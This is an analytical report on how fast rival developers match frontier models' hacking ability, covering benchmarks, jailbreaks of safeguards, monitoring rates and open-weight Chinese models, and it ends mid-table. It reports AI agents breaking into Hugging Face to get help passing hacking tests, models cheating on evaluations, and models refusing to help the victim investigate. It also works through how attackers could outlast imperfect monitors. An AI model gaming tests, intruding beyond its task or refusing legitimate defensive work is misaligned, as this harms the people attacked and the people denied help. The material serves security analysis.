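Suppose that on every task one model's odds of success are ten times another's. On tasks that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time, a gap of 41 points. On tasks that the weaker model solves 95% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.5% of the time, a gap of less than five points. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but on the easier tasks the weaker model's score is already too close to 100% for the stronger one to beat it by much. Researchers call such a test saturated. A test can also be too hard to show the difference clearly. If the weaker model solves 1% of the tasks, the stronger one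 solves only 9%.

By April several hacking tests were close to saturated. AISI's suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. Anthropic had looked for a public exploit test hard enough for Mythos Preview and found none. Two demanding tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out in the following weeks.

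Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, including the two new ones, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a typical leading model would have reached GPT-5.5's level around the end of July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November, so the two models were about three months apart. These estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5. The index also consists mostly of tests about exploits.

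### What a lag means when ability doubles every few months

A three-month lag matters more when models are improving quickly. AISI measures the pace of improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates the lengths of its narrow tasks by timing people on more than a third of them and asking experts about the rest.

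In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

If the time horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival can.

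| Lead | If ability doubles every 8 months | If ability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.09 times as long | 1.16 times as long |
| 3 months | 1.30 times | 1.56 times |
| 6 months | 1.68 times | 2.42 times |

At the faster pace, a model that is one month ahead can manage tasks only 16% longer, a difference AISI's tests could hardly detect. A model that is six months ahead can manage tasks well over twice as long, which puts an attacker limited to the lagging model at a real disadvantage.

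Suppose a developer holds back a model that can handle tasks twice as long as any rival's. By the same formula, rivals would take eight months to catch up at the older pace and 4.7 months at the newer one. As progress speeds up, the developer therefore has to make larger jumps in ability to give defenders the same head start.

These estimates have wide margins of error, although leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0, and the research group METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. The longest task in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't measure the horizons of the strongest models well. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the range, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In a later post, AISI reported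 that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. In July it reported finding models that cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on small differences in score.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5

Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI released its next strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later in the summer. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a post by the security vendor Penligent, quotes the ExploitBench scores that OpenAI published at the launch: 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 had been far behind Mythos Preview on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched it, but by then Anthropic had the slightly better Mythos 5.

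Small differences in ExploitBench scores mean little when different organisations run the test. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2%, 17 points less than the figure in OpenAI's table. CAISI counted the share of all available points that a model captured. Anthropic counts the points that a model captures at least once in three attempts. OpenAI counts those it captures at least once in five, and gives full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends in arbitrary code execution. In September, after changing its scoring and the way it ran the test, OpenAI published a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was five points higher than its previous score, a larger difference than the earlier gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.

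CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, gives a somewhat different ranking. It tests whole attacks, based on real incidents, on networks with monitoring and simulated employees. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% at its launch and Mythos Preview 29.2%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27%, which would put it close to Mythos Preview and behind Mythos 5. The choice of scenarios affects these scores too. Mythos 5 completed 47.0% when Anthropic ran nine of the scenarios in July.

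Completing "The Last Ones" had become less unusual by July, when UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had done it. The best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. On ExploitBench they averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and they achieved arbitrary code execution on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

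Anthropic's models give the clearest evidence on which skills spread first, because one company ran the same tests on all of them. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 to the public, with safeguards. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, reproduces AISI's findings. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly protected networks. On "Doing Life", a new range with antivirus software and some other basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average.

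Anthropic also tested how well the models find flaws in open-source programs and turn them into exploits. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of its targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%, but Opus 5 took complete control of only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on old flaws in Firefox, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 5, the publicly released model, had caught up at finding flaws within about seven weeks but was still well behind at exploiting them. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also fit the pattern that a lead lasts longest in building exploits.

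### GPT-6 Astra and after

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and classed it as its first model with critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Opus 5. The benchmark was saturated about four months after it appeared.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the perfect score. In one task the model could not build an exploit for the flaw it had been given, so it used a different V8 flaw it recalled from the following year. OpenAI therefore made a second version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, so the advance was real and larger than the original test could show. During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found and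 used two flaws that nobody had known about.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms the jump on other tasks. Irregular tested the models on real software and devices without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra met its objective in 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. GPT-6 Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but it went further when OpenAI's own experts set it to break into a widely used, well-protected browser. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the official release's protections. It adapted the chain to the official release in another 12 hours.

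Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra only with another OpenAI model, so its results don't show how far behind Anthropic was. OpenAI's table has a few scores for both companies, and the most useful are from ExploitGym. This benchmark contains 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives credit only for complete exploits. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 30.4%. Fable 5.1's score is presumably for the underlying model without its safeguards, since the public version passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a complete exploit, so GPT-6 Astra solved roughly two-thirds of what was possible and Anthropic's model a little under half. But Anthropic stops each attempt after two or six hours, while OpenAI limits only the number of tokens. This difference could account for part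 of the gap.

ExploitBench results don't show which company was ahead. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with its hacking safeguards lifted, produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs (54%), up from 132 for Mythos 5. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, because it is a rate per attempt, while OpenAI gives full marks for one success in five attempts. When the test software urged Mythos 5.1 to keep trying, it captured an average of 12.61 of the 16 points (79%) in a single attempt, and pooling several attempts can only raise that score. Pooling three attempts raised Mythos 5's score from 68% to 78%. By OpenAI's method, Mythos 5.1 might well score around 90% or more, so the models could be quite close.

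Both companies released newer models in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2. By late that month, AISI had published no stand-alone report on the hacking ability of either, or of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or any model from xAI or Meta. In September it had examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without permission, rather than how well it could hack. AISI shares some results with developers, as it did for Opus 5, so it may have tested models that don't appear on its website.

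Google and Meta appear to have been well behind in the first half of the year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench in the companies' own safety reports. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same test. Gemini 3 Pro's score is weak evidence about Gemini 4, which is a later model. OpenAI's September table includes another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but gives no hacking scores for it. That model scored 73.8% on one software engineering test, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, but was far behind on another. AISI regards hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in coding and working independently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* infers from this that several companies' models may be gaining it at roughly the same time. Google could therefore have closed much of the gap without setting out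 to.

### How long rivals took to catch up

The matching lag is the time between one developer's model reaching a level of hacking ability and a rival's model reaching it. For open-weight models, AISI measures a lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. The table uses much the same method for American closed models. Where a release date is uncertain, it gives the range consistent with the evidence.

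| Level of ability (2026) | First model | First match by a rival | Matching lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% on AISI's expert tasks, with some full attacks on "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | 23 days or less |
| Completing "Cooling Tower" | Newer Mythos Preview, May | None that AISI had tested by July | At least two months |
| About 74% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.6 Sol, between 9 June and 3 September | Two to five months |
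| 78% on ExploitBench | Mythos 5, 9 June | GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, by 3 September | 86 days or less |
| GPT-6 Astra's level | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 possible | Unknown: no like-for-like scores |
| Mythos Preview's level, for Google | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Gemini 4 possible; Gemini 3 Pro well behind | Unknown: no comparable score for Gemini 4 |
| Mythos Preview's level, for Meta | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Muse Spark well behind | Unknown: no comparable score for later models |
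| Mythos Preview's level, for xAI | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Unknown | Unknown: no comparable score |

OpenAI trailed Mythos Preview by less than a month on attacks against a weakly defended network and by two to five months on exploits. These lags are two different values of mᵢ for the same rival in the head-start formula. People who thought in April that Anthropic had already lost its lead were using the shorter lag. The longer lag is more relevant to Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back, which it made mainly because of the model's exploits.

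The dates are when the companies or AISI made announcements, and the models existed earlier. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before AISI published its results. These unannounced periods could considerably lengthen or shorten a lag of 23 days, but they matter less for a lag of several months.

The scores missing from the table for Google, Meta and xAI would matter only if they were strong, because the formula depends on the first rival to offer an ability. A strong score for Gemini 4, for example, could shorten the time that Anthropic or OpenAI had before anyone matched it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a settled lead. Anthropic was ahead at building exploits from April until at least June, but OpenAI had the higher scores by September, so each has had to plan for the other to catch up within months.

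## Whether a rival's guarded release ends the head start

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking ability in six to 18 months. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public by the end of that month. Anthropic kept its whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards that blocked some of what it could do, so neither company offered its model's full hacking ability to everyone. This weakens The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution.

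### What a model can do and what the public can get

The government testers who found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview used it under different conditions from a customer's. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says AISI and CAISI each received a version like the one on sale and another that refused fewer hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its usual test conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off.

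OpenAI later measured how much its safeguards take away. It gave two models the kinds of task that security teams need, first with the public safeguards and then with Daybreak Blue, the basic tier of its trusted-access programme. OpenAI reports these completion rates:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, public | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, public | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
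| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better at hacking than the other model, but a member of the public gets slightly less from it. Anthropic reports an even sharper difference with Fable 5, whose classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in Anthropic's test, and OpenAI designed its test to check that defenders could still work. The results therefore apply to users who ask plainly and give up when the model refuses.

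The two companies also block different things. OpenAI lets anyone use GPT-5.6 to look for flaws in code, provided a person leads the work. It forbids long autonomous searches for flaws and chaining exploits against other people's live systems. Anthropic treats requests to find flaws as ambiguous, and Fable 5's classifiers block them along with clearly harmful requests. An attacker can therefore get some help finding flaws from OpenAI's public model without a jailbreak. Help building exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had its clearest lead, is much harder to get from either company.

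### Who gets more, and on what terms

Both companies sell a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people they have vetted. The table shows the terms in August 2026, before Astra's release.

| Form of access | Who can have it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public models | Anyone | Everyday security work, but no autonomous flaw-hunting at scale and no exploit chains |
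| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | The same general models with fewer blocks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved users whose authorised work includes advanced research | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained for security work |
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 on hacking |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted organisations | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks |
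| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Flaws found by Mythos 5 and suggested patches, with no direct use of the model |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | The model with its hacking safeguards lifted |

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview for security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Even these users ran into refusals, and the model completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced techniques. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the same requests. After security researchers complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

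Claude Security gives customers only a list of flaws and suggested patches, so they can't ask the model for an exploit. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from letting users steer the model directly. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns. This condition matters because a list of unpatched flaws in a popular open-source program would also be useful to an attacker. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add Mythos-class models to its Cyber Verification Program for tasks such as checking whether a reported flaw is real.

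Vetting creates a weak point, because an attacker may find it easier to steal a trusted user's account than to break the public safeguards. OpenAI lists compromised identities among the threats it plans for, and from September it required individual Daybreak members to log in with hardware security keys. It also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk.

Both developers monitor what users do. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over each conversation to flag anything related to hacking. A second model then reads the flagged material more closely and can block the answer. If an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI reviews it with automated tools and sometimes human reviewers, and can then impose stricter limits or ban the user. Anthropic had been storing all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, but in September it introduced a way to monitor business customers without keeping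 their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

Google has joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still need and how easily others could find the technique. Helping to draft the scale doesn't show how strictly Google guards its Gemini models. Safeguards at Google and Meta mattered less in the first half of 2026, when their models were far behind at hacking. If Google, Meta or xAI catches up at building exploits, its terms of access will matter as much to the head start as OpenAI's do.

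### Astra's "critical" rating

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September was the hardest test of this arrangement. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the critical threshold for hacking in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws and write working exploits, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
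- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The rating rests largely on OpenAI's own trials. Its experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no hints, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra broke into a well-protected browser and found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Two such targets may not amount to the "many" that the definition requires, and Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened ones. OpenAI seems to have erred on the side of caution in interpreting its evidence.

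OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might reach the threshold, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards, which delayed the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company would sell the model broadly but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members getting them later. Astra went on sale on 3 September.

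Under Glasswing in April, Anthropic gave selected defenders the whole model and withheld it from the public. OpenAI instead released most of Astra to the public at once in September and staged only access to its hacking abilities. Most defenders had to wait for those abilities. Because OpenAI had given up the simpler protection of keeping the model off the market, only its safeguards kept attackers from using them in the meantime. If the safeguards had failed in the first week, attackers could have had the full model before most of the vetted defenders did.

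### How well the safeguards hold

During testing for GPT-5.5's launch, AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had found, but that doesn't replace a second attempt by AISI.

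The results for GPT-5.6 Sol matter more to the head start, because it was the first OpenAI model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, 93 days after the Glasswing announcement, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long autonomous tasks, including exploit development, without seeming to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

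AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, follow the monitoring model's reasoning and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal without this help would need longer, but how much longer is unclear.

OpenAI has shown that it can repair a known weakness in its safeguards. It spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips looking for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. The protection came from the safeguards around the model, which held the same jailbreak to 10.0% of tasks at first and to none after repairs.

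Those layers also miss things. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of the high-risk hacking content, compared with 94.8% for biology. Suppose an attacker needs ten forbidden answers and each attempt has a 19.4% chance of slipping through. The attacker would need about 52 attempts on average, and the monitor would catch about 42 of them. That is a lot of warnings for one account, so banning users adds substantial protection when filtering is imperfect. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it raises the chance of success on all ten answers at once, leaving few warnings on which to base a ban.

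Fable 5 did better at its launch. By 12 June, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One outside partner made harmful requests both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Amazon's researchers found a technique that led to the model's suspension, but several weaker models could also identify the flaws it exposed.

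Fable 5 is not necessarily hundreds of times harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI's specialists spent the six hours on GPT-5.5, while many of the hours spent on Fable 5 came from bounty hunters of varying skill. AISI was already making progress on Fable 5 after only a brief first look. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make one hard to find and to detect a successful attack before anyone could use it on a large scale.

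Safeguards can improve fast. AISI found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. A fortyfold increase on six hours would be 240 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. That might deter a lone criminal, but a team of ten could finish in under a week. Safeguards may also be harder to design for hacking than for other subjects, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

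Astra's safeguards appear stronger than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59%. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even with feedback on what the safeguards were blocking. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and took steps to block them. OpenAI's account of this testing doesn't include any attempt by AISI, which had beaten the safeguards of both earlier models.

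### What strict safeguards cost defenders

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking hacking tests and looking for information that would help them pass, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, and then paused the training of new models for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reports.

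The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack. Its staff had to show them the attacker's commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish this from an attempt to launch an attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts how the company reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events and found that the agents had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Because the model ran locally, Hugging Face did not have to send the logs, which contained stolen passwords, outside the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it replaced the affected credentials and tightened controls on its computing clusters.

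OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial service would have prevented the break-in, but the attacking models were running without them. The safeguards therefore hindered only the victim. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble, according to Fortune (2026). The case better supports Brockman's advice to get trusted access before an emergency. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme.

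False alarms do less harm but affect many more people. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a security team would trigger them far more often than a novelist would. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report also flags more harmless coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Defenders outside the trusted programmes get a head start over attackers only from what they can use, so each of these blocks reduces it.

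### Whether attackers go where the safeguards are weakest

An attacker refused by one company can open an account with another. If each company's safeguards have a 20% chance of being broken in a given month, independently of the others, an attacker who can choose among four equally capable services has a 59% chance of finding at least one with broken safeguards that month. Strong safeguards at three of the companies do little good if the fourth has weak ones.

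Hugging Face made this kind of switch within days, though as a defender. Soni and Singh of Reuters reported fears that other American customers would follow it to Chinese suppliers. Attackers have a stronger reason to move, because they can't pass the vetting. The security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents, which nobody can withdraw, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But this doesn't show that the hackers had first been turned away from a closed service, or that they had compared several. It is reasonable to infer that attackers move from one closed service to another in search of the weakest safeguards, but this hasn't been established.

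The weakest service may also change from month to month. In the week that OpenAI announced its limits on Astra, Anthropic released updated models that could interrupt some users over hacking about 60% less often per session. A more accurate classifier can achieve this without letting more attacks through. If Anthropic has instead narrowed its safety margin, a minor jailbreak is more likely to reach something harmful.

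### How much of the head start survives

The public version of GPT-5.5 could help people look for flaws, so Anthropic's partners lost much of whatever head start they had in finding them. They kept most of their head start in building exploits, mainly because GPT-5.5 was worse at this than Mythos Preview. From July, when GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, that head start depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

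The effect of such a release can be put roughly into numbers. Let a rival release a guarded model t months after defenders get access, and let the same ability become available without safeguards after T months. If an attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction a of the time between the two dates, then

share of the head start that survives = 1 − a(T − t) / T

If a guarded release comes after one month and an unguarded one after seven, defenders keep the full seven-month head start as long as attackers never have a working jailbreak. They keep 91% of it if attackers have one a tenth of the time, 57% if they have one half the time, and 14% if they always have one. The actual fraction can't be calculated from AISI's tests, because they measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak and not how long it lasts before the developer blocks it.

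The formula also overstates the defenders' advantage in one respect. It counts days of access, but an attacker may need only a few. Exploits written in one productive week remain useful until the owners of the vulnerable systems install the patches.

For people who lack the skill or patience to break safeguards, *a* is close to zero, and nearly all of the head start in building exploits remains. This group includes most would-be attackers and gains the most from a model that can do the difficult parts of an attack.

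An organised criminal group can buy a jailbreak or hire someone to find one. The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the group would sometimes succeed, but would lose accounts and have to start again. Defenders would keep perhaps half of their head start against such a group, though that is a guess. They will keep more where the safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's seemed at launch.

A guarded release probably preserves little of the head start against the intelligence service of a large state. Such a service can keep a team working on jailbreaks, run many accounts and steal the identities of vetted users. It also already has skilled hackers, so it gains less from the model than a criminal group would.

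## Chinese developers: how near they are and whether they hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic were each other's nearest rivals in 2026, and each kept its strongest models on its own guarded service. Chinese developers were months further behind, but several of them publish their models' weights, after which they can no longer keep attackers out. In the head-start formula, such a developer has a late matching date mᵢ and a holding-back time dᵢ close to zero. The developers of two of the strongest Chinese models of the summer planned to publish the weights 11 and 14 days after they began selling access.

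### Closed and open Chinese models

Some Chinese companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba has generally kept the largest models of its Qwen family, the Max line, on its own service and published the weights of smaller ones. ByteDance has done much the same with its Seed models. The security company 360 has built a specialised system that uses AI models to find software flaws.

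There is little outside evidence on how well closed Chinese models can hack. The reports that AISI and CAISI published in July cover only Chinese models whose weights have been published or promised, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Some scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from a competitor, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.ai published with its own model's weights, reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, six points below GLM-5.3. Z.ai also ran Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym, the test of complete exploits, where it again did worse than GLM-5.3. These scores are weak evidence because Z.ai had no reason to get the best out of a rival's model. Z.ai gave no scores for ByteDance's Seed models.

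How well Alibaba's and ByteDance's safeguards would hold is as uncertain as how much their models could do for an attacker.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models and also publish the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to publish the weights in about two weeks.

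### Four to seven months behind, until August

In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The short end of that range comes from narrow tasks, where AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 problems. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old by then. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. The headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on whole attacks,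 which was longer than seven months.

AISI trusted the range results less than those from the narrow tasks, because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone who has downloaded a model can spend as long as they like tuning it.

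The Chinese models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for DeepSeek's weaker ability.

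GLM-5.2 matched only closed models that came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

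AISI and CAISI both found few safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI presented without any sign of malice.

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model went on sale and four days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compares this with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the top American models did so in an average of 20.

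On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. That success rate may still be enough for an attacker, because if each attempt has a 10% chance, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

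### GLM-5.3 and what CyberGym measures

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, the name it still uses in China. The company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out 59 days earlier. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and rewards it for succeeding at particular tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but did not intend it to get so much better at exploiting them.

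This means a developer can more than double its exploit score in two months without building a new base model, which makes it less likely that rivals will take long to match a leading model. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another group with enough computing power and a good set of training tasks could have tried the same thing, whatever Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's most striking claim was that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. CyberGym tests models on 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The model passes if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one.

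CyberGym is closer to a test of reproducing known flaws than of finding them, because it gives the model a description of what to look for. News reports described it as a test of finding flaws, but *GLM-5.3* (2026), a review of the benchmarks by the Italian technology site noze, points out that it measures something else. In a real search, most of the work is telling real flaws from false alarms. When CyberGym's developers let models look for new flaws, the models produced 759 crashes, from which people checking by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

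The scores are also too close to rank the leading models. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 could easily be chance. Even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, less than seven points behind Mythos 5, although the two were more than 50 points apart on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 is well behind, according to Z.ai's own exploit scores. The table shows these scores alongside the government test results for the two earlier models. A dash means the model has no score in that set of results.

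| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
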